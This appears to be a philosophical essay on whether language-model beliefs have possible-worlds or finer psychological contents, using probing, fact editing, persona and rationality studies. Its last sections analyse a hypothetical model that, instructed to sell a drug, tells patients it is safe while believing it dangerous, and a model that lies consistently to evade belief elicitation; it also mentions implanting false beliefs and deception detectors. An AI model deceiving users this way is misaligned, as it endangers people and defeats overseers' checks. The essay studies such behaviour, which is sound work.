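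In a note, Herrmann and Levinstein remark that most of this work measures belief in sentences. They suggest studying how the model itself represents possibility, "in a way that is more natively propositional". They don't say how, but we could do this with Othello. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position with the same player to move. We could check whether a probe reads the same board after both sequences and whether the model makes the same predictions. If so, the model's states group move sequences by the situation they lead to, as we would expect on a theory based on possibilities. This method works only for contingent matters, so it can't help with 221.

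### Sentences containing "not"

Negation provides a simple test of coherence, because a believer who accepts a sentence should reject its negation. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test on LLaMA 30b, using sentences from Azaria and Mitchell about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. Probes trained without any scientific facts classified 81–83% of such facts correctly. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same probes were right only 37–41% of the time, which is worse than guessing (about 50%). When the researchers added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

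They also tried a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻ by minimising

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term pushes the two readings to add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from giving a reading of 0.5 for every sentence. In Levinstein and Herrmann's version, the probes satisfied both terms almost perfectly but were only 50–57% accurate. At the last layer, their average reading was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for negated sentences. The probes had learnt to detect the word "not", which is enough to make every pair add up to 1.

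These failures involved an old model and training data with few negations, and later results are better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that uses activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to distinguish unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues found two truth directions where earlier researchers had looked for one. One direction applies to sentences generally, and the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

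A simplified calculation shows how this could explain the 2023 failures. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that truth shifts the activations by

t*g* + ts*q*,

where *g* is the general direction and *q* the one that depends on polarity. For affirmative sentences the shift is t(*g* + *q*), so a probe trained only on those learns the direction *g* + *q*. For negated sentences the shift is t(*g* − *q*), and the probe's score is

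t(*g* + *q*) · (*g* − *q*) = t(|*g*|² − |*q*|²).

If *q* is longer than *g*, the score has the wrong sign and the probe does worse than guessing. If they are about equally long, the probe can do little better than guessing.

The quantity ts is the truth value of the sentence with "not" removed. So when the model processes "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its activations would encode both that the whole sentence is false and that the negated part is true. A set of possible worlds has no such part, because the content of a negated sentence is just the set of worlds where the unnegated sentence is false. Stalnaker could reply that this extra structure belongs to the form of the representation, which he never counted as content. To challenge that reply, we would need pairs like "Penguins can't fly" and "Penguins are flightless", which are true in the same worlds although only one contains a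 negation. If the difference in activations led the model to draw different conclusions from the two sentences, a role theorist would have reason to say their contents differ.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They applied linear probes to the main stream of activations running through the layers and to single attention heads, the components that move information between words. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training probes on varied data yielded directions that worked across topics. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard accounts, including minimal functionalism, on which a state counts as a belief if it plays enough of a belief's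 role.

The weakest result therefore concerns the condition that bears most on sameness of content. Moderate coherence could result from imperfect probes, a fragmented believer, or a believer whose contents are more fine-grained than sets of worlds. An overall score doesn't distinguish these explanations. We would learn more from the particular failures, since trouble with long logical combinations would point to limits on processing, and trouble with two names for one thing to modes of presentation.

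### Reading the parts of a content

A truth probe classifies a whole sentence as true or false. Feng and colleagues (2024) built *propositional probes*, which are designed to decode what the model represents piece by piece. As Chalmers explains, one probe finds names in a text and another finds countries. A third matches each name to its country by checking whether their activations share values along certain directions. The output is a list of claims such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

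Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple template sentences, and the probes still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. So the model arrived at similar internal states from very different wordings. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar for single concepts in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features were active in all three languages, alongside others specific to the language of the answer. Possible-worlds theorists would expect translations to share a state, and so would role theorists if the model reasons equally well in each language. The finding counts mainly against the view that models track only particular words.

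LivesIn(Greg, Italy) has the form of a structured proposition, with a relation and two objects, because Feng and colleagues designed probes that can output nothing else. A complete list of who lives where also determines which arrangements of people and countries the text leaves open, so we could report the same measurement as a set of possibilities.

The choice of categories can matter more than this. Friedman and Duede note that probes of Othello models gave very different results when researchers classified squares relative to the player instead of as black or white. Nanda and colleagues found a linear code in terms of "mine" and "yours". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, so they convey the same facts about the board, but the model's states fit the player-relative description much better. Friedman and Duede use the case to warn against projecting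 researchers' concepts onto a model. It also suggests that internal measurements can reveal something like a mode of presentation, similar to the difference between "I am in danger" and "Ned Block is in danger".

Content also has to stay separate from attitude. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, told models that Anna believes a cup is blue although it is red. Capable models answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. Steele and colleagues found that one mechanism holds the colour and a separate one selects whether to read Anna's colour or the real one. According to their summary of the results, transferring the colour's representation between the belief and reality frames moved the model's answer 87–95% of the way in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The selecting mechanism transferred at most 16%. So these models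 seem to represent "blue" in the same way whether it is what Anna thinks or what is true. A content shared by different attitudes should behave this way, though a colour is only part of a content, and Anna's belief isn't the model's own.

### Changing one fact

Researchers can also change what a model has learnt and see which sentences the change affects. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first used *causal tracing* to look for the activations on which a model's recall of a fact depends.

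1. They ran a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and recorded the activations that led to "Paris".
2. They ran it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that the model no longer answered "Paris".
3. They put back the original activations, a few at a time, to find out which ones restored the answer.

The most important activations, apart from those just before the output, were in the middle of the network, at the words for the subject. Meng and colleagues suggested that this earlier site corresponds to knowing an abstract fact and the later one to saying a concrete word. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the method on Gemma-2-2B to choose which layers to edit. Meng and colleagues' own editing method, ROME, makes a small change to the weights at one layer so that the model places the tower in Rome.

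*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* proposes, on its project page, to tell a change in a model's knowledge from a superficial change in its language by checking whether the change carries over to other wordings of the same fact. This is a practical test for sameness of content, and it works well for some rewordings. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote that the tower was across from St Peter's Basilica.

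The edits don't carry over to some other rewordings. In *But is it really in Rome* (2022), Thibodeau tested the method, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a prompt about Rome that didn't name the tower still led the model to write about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris could still bring up the Eiffel Tower. After an edit to say that cheese comes from cow dung, the model still said that "fromage" comes from milk. When he changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model gave English if the prompt used her name but French if it described her by a film she had been in.

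The edit shows that GPT-2 had more than one way to retrieve the information, but not that it had one content for "cheese" and another for "fromage". ROME changes what the model retrieves when it processes particular words, and such a change might itself create the difference. Similarly, if a surgeon could alter what a bilingual person associates with "cheese" and leave "fromage" alone, the operation might create a disagreement between two words that had always expressed one belief. GPT-2 is also a poor model for testing bilingual concepts because it learnt mainly from English text.

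The edits spread in a way that fits neither theory of content. Changing "cheese" sometimes changed "cheddar" and "feta", as it should if all cheese comes from the same source. But changing "cheddar" affected "cheese" even more than it affected "cheddar", even though the origin of one variety doesn't determine the origin of cheese in general. Thibodeau thinks such edits affect whatever is nearby in the model's activations, which is different from being entailed or having the same inferential role.

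Editing benchmarks now test different rewordings separately. *UniEdit* (2025), for example, tests rephrasings, reversed relations and different names for the subject. In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling should give the same sibling to Prince Roger Nelson. Failing that test counts as a defect in the edit. This is correct if contents are sets of worlds, since both names refer to the same man. A follower of Frege could answer that the edit successfully changed one content and left another alone, just as someone could tell Lois something about Superman without changing her beliefs about Clark Kent.

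Reversed relations seem to depend on how a particular model stores them. Suppose that a model represents two people by lists of numbers *a* and *b*, and the relation "husband" by a table of numbers M, and scores the claim that *b* is *a*'s husband as *a*ᵀM*b*. Since

*a*ᵀM*b* = *b*ᵀMᵀ*a*,

the same table, read the other way round, gives the score for the reversed relation. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) looked for structure of this kind in small models and made 50 edits to husband relations in each. How far an edit spread to the facts it entailed was linked to how clearly a probe could find the structure. Models that could reverse relations also kept unrelated facts more intact. So one-way edits, like the reversal failures that come from training, give us little reason to posit a difference in content.

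*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested how deeply models believe facts that researchers have implanted, by checking whether a model applied the fact to distantly related questions, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether probes could distinguish the fact from the model's genuine knowledge. Simple prompting and targeted edits to the weights did badly. Training on many synthetic documents that treated the fact as true often succeeded, but not for facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Suppose a shallow edit is meant to make a model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. On an inferential-role theory, the model may never have acquired that belief, because it draws so few of the right inferences. A defender of possible-worlds contents can say that the edit changed one of the model's belief states and left the others as they were.

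### Belief, acceptance and fragments

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can settle such questions. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which Norby also raised. Someone can go along with a friend's remark about a gold tooth without believing it. Like a belief, an acceptance can be true, guide behaviour, apply to many subjects and fit with other assumptions. So a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still be an acceptance.

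Philosophers distinguish beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, from acceptances, which change with what is at stake in practice. Friedman and Duede think a classifier trained to match "true" and "false" labels is too crude to detect this difference. They also doubt that a classifier could reveal fragmented beliefs, because if each context can bring out a different belief, we have to observe the believer in many contexts. Borrowing an example from neuroscience, they say that nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather, so they recommend starting from behaviour and varying the prompts, the tools available and the earlier conversation.

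They are right about many existing experiments. A study that runs isolated sentences through a model under one condition, as the negation tests did, can't detect a belief that changes with the condition. The best reply is that the fault is in how researchers have used probes, and that they could correct it by varying the context while they take readings. For example, they could separately vary the credibility of a claim's source and the model's expected reward for acting on the claim. If the reading changes with the source's credibility but not with the reward, the state resembles a belief. If the reading changes with the reward, the state resembles an acceptance.

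Behavioural tests are ambiguous in the same way. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts what it said in another context may then be honest both times, though someone who sees only the two answers could easily take the second for a pretence. Smith and colleagues add that many of the difficulties they describe also affect methods that don't look inside the model.

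The reply depends on the probe working in every context, so uniformity would have to hold across contexts as well as subjects. If the probe's reading changes from one prompt to another, the model may have reached a different verdict, or it may have encoded the same verdict in another way. To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could push the activations along the probe's direction under both prompts and see whether the answers change in the same way.

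We could train a linear probe on other numbers and use it to read the activations of the imaginary model that calls 221 prime when it must answer in one word, just before it answers. If the reading is "not prime", and intervening confirms that the probe works under this prompt, the information is present but isn't controlling the answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* makes the general point that a wrong answer doesn't always mean a model is unable to determine the truth. If the reading is "prime", the one-word answer is the same, but the model has reached the wrong verdict under this prompt. It may still reach the right one after written division.

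## Whether belief attribution to language models needs psychological contents

Even if readings from inside a model confirm that it reached opposite verdicts under two prompts, the verdicts might concern one content or two. Frege's puzzle about Lois Lane suggests an argument that they concern two. Suppose a company sells the same drug as Velorin in Europe and as Tacodil in the United States, and the drug is dangerous with grapefruit juice. A model that advises patients says "no" when asked whether Velorin is safe with grapefruit juice, but "yes" when asked the same about Tacodil.

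1. One believer gives both answers.
2. It believes that Velorin is dangerous with grapefruit juice and disbelieves that Tacodil is.
3. Its evidence is the same both times.
4. Velorin is Tacodil, so the two claims are true in exactly the same possible worlds.
5. A believer with the same evidence does not both believe and disbelieve one content.
6. So the two claims have different contents, and contents are finer than sets of worlds.

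The argument adapts a puzzle about people to language models. The work on language models discussed below addresses other questions, so we have to infer how it bears on the argument's premises.

The drug example suits the argument better than the 221 example because the model may have learnt nothing that implies the two names belong to one drug. Like Lois, it can be ignorant without having reasoned badly. Structured propositions don't distinguish the contents either, since they would contain the same drug under either name. So if the argument works, the contents must differ in how the model thinks about the drug, which is a matter of psychology.

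Stalnaker could reject premise 4 by saying that what the model really disbelieves is that people use "Tacodil" for a dangerous drug, which is false in worlds where the name refers to something else. This is the metalinguistic reply, and a model with that belief about the word would give exactly the same advice as this one. Anyone who can accept such contents whenever a model makes a mistake about a name can reject the argument at that premise, but the remaining premises are doubtful too.

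### Who gives the two answers

The two questions would normally come from different people in different conversations. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates for a believer in such cases. The obvious candidate is the model itself, the function that the weights and architecture define. They report that Chalmers rejects it because a model is an abstract thing that need not be running anywhere, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent character fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a data centre in New York may process one turn of a conversation and one in Texas the next, while a single chip serves many conversations at once.

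That leaves the instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of the hardware. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a chain of instances that take over a conversation from one another. If a service switches models halfway through a conversation, the thread continues, but Beckmann and Butlin argue that a mind would not, because the new model has to process the transcript again and build its own internal states.

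They add two candidates based on *personas*, by which they mean stable characters that a model can take on and return to, such as the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. A mind might be the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active, or it might be the machinery in a model that produces a given persona wherever that persona appears. The number of believers behind two conflicting answers depends on which candidate we choose.

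| Candidate | Separate conversations, same persona | One conversation, same persona | One conversation, persona changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | one | one | one |
| Instance or thread | two | one | one |
| Persona within an instance | two | one | two |
| Persona across a model's conversations | one | one | two |

Most experiments on wording compare separate contexts. If instances are the believers, those experiments compare different believers, so premise 1 is false of those experiments.

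But we can easily repair the premise by copying one long conversation just before the patient's next message, then asking about Velorin in one copy and about Tacodil in the other. Before the copying, a single instance was already disposed to give both answers. If beliefs persist when nobody is asking about them, that instance had whatever beliefs lay behind the two dispositions. We could also ask both questions in one conversation. The model would then compute its second answer from a text that includes the first, but this would remove the conflict only if the model connected the two names.

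The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even one conversation has a lasting believer in it, because successive steps share little except the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin answer with a description of the mechanism. For each token it processes, the network stores lists of numbers that later steps can look up. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

such links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of what passes along them resembles a plan. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a state representing "rabbit" was active before the line began, and it shaped the words that led up to the rhyme. The amount of traffic proves nothing about belief, but the rhyme is decent evidence that an instance can form a state at one moment and act on it later.

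A change of persona is harder to judge. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the direction in a model's activations that separates true claims from false ones depended on the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues, however, found that convincing role-play of historical figures leaves a model's representations of truth largely intact. So a model playing Charles Darwin probably keeps its usual beliefs, and nothing it says as Darwin conflicts with them. Narrow training, for example on insecure code, can turn a model broadly malicious. The changes in its representations of truth are then more extensive, so there may be a real conflict.

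Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether a change of persona during a conversation is one believer changing its mind or a second believer replacing the first. They compare the case with Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. Gage kept his memories, and people generally regard him as the same person before and after the accident. A new persona likewise has access to the states formed earlier in the conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin think counts against the view that it is a new mind.

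Others have argued that characters themselves have beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the characters in our conversations with models are real, and that we can make sense of them as having minds. *The Artificial Self* argues that the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent places to draw an AI's boundary. If so, premise 1 is neither true nor false until we say which boundary we are using.

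Still, we can't posit a new believer every time two answers disagree. In an essay on whether models have beliefs, Wilder points out that any behaviour looks rational if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs to the agent, so attributions are useless without some standard of what an agent ought to believe. They are also useless if we can posit as many agents as we like. If every answer had its own believer, no answer could contradict another, and none would help us predict the next. In the branching experiment on reasoning, Smolin and Wilder could usually still predict a model's answers to some extent from what it had said after a different line of reasoning about the same case. We would lose that information if we treated each instance as a separate believer.

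### What a question tells the model

Premise 3 can fail because the wording of a question can be evidence. A patient who asks about Tacodil is probably American. If the patient writes "Tacodil is safe with grapefruit juice, isn't it?", the model also has some reason to think that it is safe. A believer with one credence function may properly respond to both pieces of evidence. To make premise 3 plausible, an experimenter could use the same patient and the same sentence each time, tell the model that a program had picked the question at random, and change only the drug's name.

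*Are language models rational?* raises the more basic worry that it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model at all. People get evidence by perceiving the world or by learning from others in conversation. A language model has no perception of its own, and when a developer edits its weights, the model is not responding to a reason. This worry seems too strong for text in a prompt. If people get evidence from what others tell them, it is hard to see why a patient's message could not be evidence for a system that uses it to work out an answer. Many assistants now also search the web and read images.

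The phrase "the same evidence" is much less clear in arithmetic. "Is the product of 13 and 17 prime?" includes two factors that are missing from "Is 221 prime?" If evidence is whatever rules out possible worlds, the factors are not evidence, because 221 has the same factors in every world. But then no proof has ever been evidence for anything, including the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. If the factors are instead extra evidence, premise 3 is false and the argument fails. This does little to help a defender of possible-worlds contents, because the extra evidence has a content of its own, which must be finer than a set of worlds. A defender would do better to say that the factors give the model access to information it already had. This keeps premise 3 and leaves premise 5 as the one to challenge.

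### Answers that do not express a belief

Premise 2 moves from what the model outputs to what it believes. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, studied the gap between the two using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents you as believing it. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models whether a speaker called Robin made sense when saying sentences like this. The models generally rated them as less sensible than ordinary sentences and more sensible than plain contradictions, as people do. But when the first half of the sentence was a line Robin had to read aloud from a worksheet, the share of the models' answers that accepted the sentence rose by an average of 40 percentage points when they answered without written reasoning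 and 53 when they reasoned in writing.

So these models can often identify when another speaker's words express a belief, but the study does not show which of their own words do. Their written reasoning suggests that they applied a remembered rule about Moore's paradox rather than working out what Robin believed. The difference between words that express a belief and words that don't still matters for anyone who interprets a model, because when a model fills in a form, continues a story or plays a pupil, its "yes" may be more like Robin's reading aloud than an assertion.

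A sincere answer can also fail to reflect what the model believes. Suppose training has given the model a habit of starting replies to patients with "yes". We can test for this habit by asking whether Tacodil is *dangerous* with grapefruit juice. If the model answers "yes" again, its first answer was poor evidence of a belief that the drug is safe.

The definition of credence in *Are language models rational?* shows how easily we could miss this. Let as(*p*) be the total probability of all the ways of answering yes to "Is it the case that *p*?", and ds(*p*) the total for all the ways of answering no. The model's credence is

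cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

If answers meaning yes have a probability of 0.72, answers meaning no have 0.08, and evasions have the remaining 0.20, the credence is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. A model that says "yes" too often could have a credence of 0.9 that Tacodil is safe and 0.9 that it is not. The definition permits this because it treats the requirement that the two add up to 1 as a norm that a believer can break. We would then call the model irrational about the drug when it only has a habit of saying "yes".

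The definition also assumes that each claim corresponds to one question. If contents are sets of worlds, "Velorin is safe" and "Tacodil is safe" are the same claim, and the formula may give that claim two credences, one for each wording. We have to choose a privileged wording, average over wordings, or allow that *p* is more fine-grained than a set of worlds. The paper doesn't discuss this choice.

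### An access table for the two names

A defender of possible-worlds contents can grant the first four premises and still reject premise 5 by using an access table, which pairs each condition with its own probability function. Under one condition the model has a high credence that the drug is dangerous, and under another it has a low credence, but the content is the same in both rows of the table.

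Suppose that the model learnt about Velorin from European texts and about Tacodil from American ones. One table has a row for European settings, where the model's credence in the danger is 0.95, and a row for American settings, where it is 0.10. The rival description gives the model one set of credences at all times, with 0.95 for the content about Velorin and 0.10 for the content about Tacodil. The two descriptions agree on the original questions but disagree on some new ones.

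| Question | Access table with rows for settings | Finer contents |
|---|---|---|
| A European patient asks about Velorin | dangerous | dangerous |
| An American patient asks about Tacodil | safe | safe |
| An American patient asks about Velorin | safe | dangerous |
| A nurse has one patient on each and asks about both | the same verdict for both | Velorin dangerous, Tacodil safe |

The American patient who asks about Velorin lets us test whether the answer depends on the setting or the name. If it depends on the name, we can keep the access table by giving it a row for each name instead of each setting. The two descriptions then predict the same answer to every question that mentions only one of the names. Elga and Rayo would think the choice between them matters little.

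The nurse's question is harder to explain with the table. It is a single prompt, so one row should govern the answer, and that row contains one probability that the drug is dangerous, which applies to both patients. If the model warns the nurse about one patient and not the other, a defender could say that the model switched rows mid-sentence, or could add beliefs about the names to the row. The first reply makes the conditions that define each row so specific that the table may predict very little. The second is the metalinguistic reply, which works as well here as it did for premise 4.

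Long inferences also separate the two descriptions. Suppose a prompt states five facts:

- Tacodil has the same active ingredient as Velorin.
- An enzyme breaks that ingredient down.
- Grapefruit juice blocks the enzyme.
- When something blocks the enzyme, the ingredient builds up in the blood.
- High levels of the ingredient are dangerous.

Let the model have a credence of 0.98 in each fact, in the row that governs its answer, and suppose that together they entail that Tacodil is dangerous with grapefruit juice. By the laws of probability, its credence in the conclusion must then be at least

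1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.90.

So the model should warn the patient. If there were one fact instead of five, the minimum would be 0.98, so adding steps should lower it only slightly as long as the model is nearly certain of each. But if contents are finer than sets of worlds, the model can accept all five facts and still call Tacodil safe, because the theory of content doesn't require it to draw the conclusion.

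If models accepted every fact when asked about each separately in the same context, but missed the conclusion more often as the chain got longer, that would count against the closed rows of an access table. Finer contents would fit this result but wouldn't have predicted it either. We would need a theory of how models combine information, and Schwarz thinks we lack such a theory for people too.

### How rational a believer has to be

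Premise 5 is plausible for Lois because she is rational. When a rational person seems to both believe and disbelieve the same thing, we look for a difference between what she believes and what she disbelieves. With a language model, we could instead conclude that it is irrational or that it has no beliefs.

*Are language models rational?* distinguishes *arational* things, to which norms of rationality don't apply, from *irrational* ones, which break norms that do apply to them. A toaster is arational, and a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. According to the paper, a model that has only learnt to predict text is arational. The text contains contradictions, and a model that reproduces them is doing what it is supposed to do. But developers also train most assistants to be truthful. If this training gives some of a model's internal states the function of being true, those states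 can be beliefs, and contradictory beliefs can't all fulfil that function.

For degrees of belief the paper relies on a theorem by James Joyce. Score credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so that a lower score is better. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that a drug is safe and 0.6 that it isn't scores

0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52

whichever is true. With 0.5 in each, the score would be 0.50 whichever is true. Joyce showed that any credences that break the laws of probability have some rival of this kind, which obeys the laws and is more accurate come what may. A believer that aims at accuracy therefore ought to obey them.

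This supports premise 5 as a norm for ordinary assistants, but the argument needs a description of what the model does, and a believer can break a norm that applies to it. The paper also explains that violations are hard to interpret because a model trained first on inconsistent text and then for truthfulness is under two conflicting demands. If American texts rarely mention grapefruit and European texts often do, the model that advises our patients may be reproducing both patterns. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues therefore trained a model from scratch on text whose inconsistencies they could control, and its probabilities appeared to track how inconsistent the text was.

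The accuracy argument sets a standard for mathematical beliefs that no believer meets, since any credence below 1 in a truth such as "221 is not prime" is less accurate than it could be. But if contents are sets of worlds and credences obey the laws of probability, we can't describe a believer who fails to meet this standard. We can still use possible worlds to judge the model, but we have to describe its failure in terms of sentences or contents finer than sets of worlds.

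Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that incoherence follows from the way language models work. Suppose a model divides its probability among three hypotheses about the chances of two events, A and B, that can't both happen.

| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
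| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If someone asks for the chance of A in one conversation, of B in another and of "A or B" in a third, and the program always outputs the most probable answer, the model's answers will be 30%, 40% and 30%. The third answer is 30% because hypotheses 2 and 3 both give that figure and together have a probability of 0.6. But the chance of "A or B" should be the sum of the other two. A model that bet at these odds, with each bet paying $100, would buy a bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happened.

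A rational person who was uncertain in the same way would average the hypotheses and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which do add up. We would get the same numbers if we drew many answers to each question according to the model's probabilities and averaged them. So in this example the error comes from reporting one hypothesis instead of the average, and we needn't suppose that the underlying probabilities are incoherent.

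Averaging doesn't help with choices. Goldstein next imagines a model that gives a probability of 0.4 to the preference ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. The model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. If it always outputs the more probable answer, it will pay a little each time to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up where it started with less money.

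Goldstein thinks this inconsistency gives us reason to doubt that models have beliefs. People are inconsistent too, but we can usually describe them as agents with some noise or a few biases. A language model's lapses are better explained by the fact that its outputs follow its token probabilities. He also doubts that the states researchers find with probes could be beliefs. Beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, by helping to determine which action is most attractive, whereas a model's internal states lead to whatever text is likely.

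In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject two inferences. The first, which they call the Performance–Existence Fallacy, is to infer from a system's bad performance that it has no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend their views, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts. The second is to infer that a system does nothing more than predict text because it predicts text. Goldstein's argument is subtler than either, since he compares two explanations of the same behaviour. But the explanation by token probabilities is hard to use for prediction, as Lederman and Mahowald pointed out, whereas Smolin and Wilder predicted strong models' decisions well from a single number. Their study did not test three-way preferences, so it does not rule out the money pump.

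Goldstein himself describes a possible solution, which is to ask all the questions in one conversation. If a capable model's earlier answers of 30% and 40% are in the context, it may answer 70%, the only figure consistent with them. The believer would then be the agent in that conversation, not the model. He wonders whether this is enough for rational belief, since someone who is consistent only because they remember their last answer may still have conflicting underlying beliefs.

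None of this incoherence gives us a reason to make contents finer than sets of possible worlds. Goldstein assumes that the model's token probabilities depend on meaning rather than wording, so that "yes" to "Is A true?" is as probable as "no" to "Is A not true?" He counts the reversal curse as a failure of this ideal. The probabilities in his tables could all be assigned to sets of possible worlds, and the outputs are still inconsistent. So before we explain a contradiction by attributing two different contents, we should check whether it comes from how the program turns probabilities into answers.

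### Different contents for different purposes

Perhaps we don't have to choose one kind of content. A pluralist would use sets of worlds to say what information a model has, and psychological contents to explain its mistakes. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether the model has learnt that a certain drug is dangerous. A set of worlds is enough for this purpose, because any user who finds the right wording can get the information out, whichever name the model learnt it under. But if a hospital wants to know why the model gave an American patient bad advice, the set of worlds doesn't explain it, because the model had the information and gave bad advice anyway.

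A psychologically individuated content contains all the information in the corresponding set of possible worlds, and more. If we know that the model believes something about the drug under the name "Velorin", we can work out in which worlds the belief is true, but we can't recover the name from those worlds. The reason to use sets of worlds is convenience, since they let us ignore distinctions that don't matter for the question at hand. But a set of worlds, together with the conditions under which the model uses the belief, would often explain the bad advice just as well as a psychologically individuated content. The pluralist can therefore say that we need more than worlds, but not that the addition must be part of the content.

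Lie detection is a practical test of whether belief attribution needs psychological contents. *Are language models rational?* describes lying as asserting something contrary to what one believes, so to catch a model lying we need to know its beliefs as well as its statements. Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark to separate honesty from accuracy in AI systems, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* points out that MASK presupposes that models have beliefs we can elicit and compare with what they say. That comparison depends on whether the belief and the statement have the same content.

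Suppose an instruction tells our model to promote Tacodil, and the model tells a patient that Tacodil is safe with grapefruit juice. When investigators ask it neutrally about Velorin, which is the same drug, it says that the drug is dangerous. If contents are sets of worlds and the model has one belief state, it has asserted the opposite of what it believes, and the investigators will record a lie. But the model may never have connected the two names. Someone who tells a customer that Clark Kent can't fly, while believing that Superman can, is mistaken and not dishonest. If the investigators used finer contents, they would not record a lie. They would reach the same verdict with an access table if they compared the model's statement with the row that was guiding the model at the time.

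So a fair test should elicit the belief in the same words as the statement, and in a context that differs only in the incentive to mislead. If the model calls Tacodil dangerous when it has no such incentive, but safe when it has been told to sell it, that is much better evidence of a lie, though not conclusive. Sales material in the instruction could have persuaded the model that the drug is safe. Investigators could check this by removing the incentive and keeping the sales material.

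They should also ask more than once. Suppose the model answers "dangerous" with a probability of 0.8 every time, whatever the incentive. Two independent answers will then disagree with a probability of

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32,

and a test that compared one statement with one elicited belief would find a discrepancy in about a third of cases without any lying at all. Asking repeatedly won't help with a model that lies consistently, though. The credence formula above depends on the model's answers to direct questions, so if the model lies in those too, the formula gives a high credence to the lie. The paper acknowledges this, and says that its account covers only the beliefs that a model reveals. For a consistent liar we would have to look at its other choices or its internal states.

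Finally, the investigators have to be questioning the same believer. If the instruction to sell only makes the assistant play a salesman, Sturgeon's results suggest that it keeps its usual beliefs, which can be compared with what it says. If the instruction brings out a different persona with its own judgments about what is true, someone who counts personas as believers should say that the assistant's belief and the salesman's statement belong to different believers, and that the mismatch alone doesn't show that either lied.
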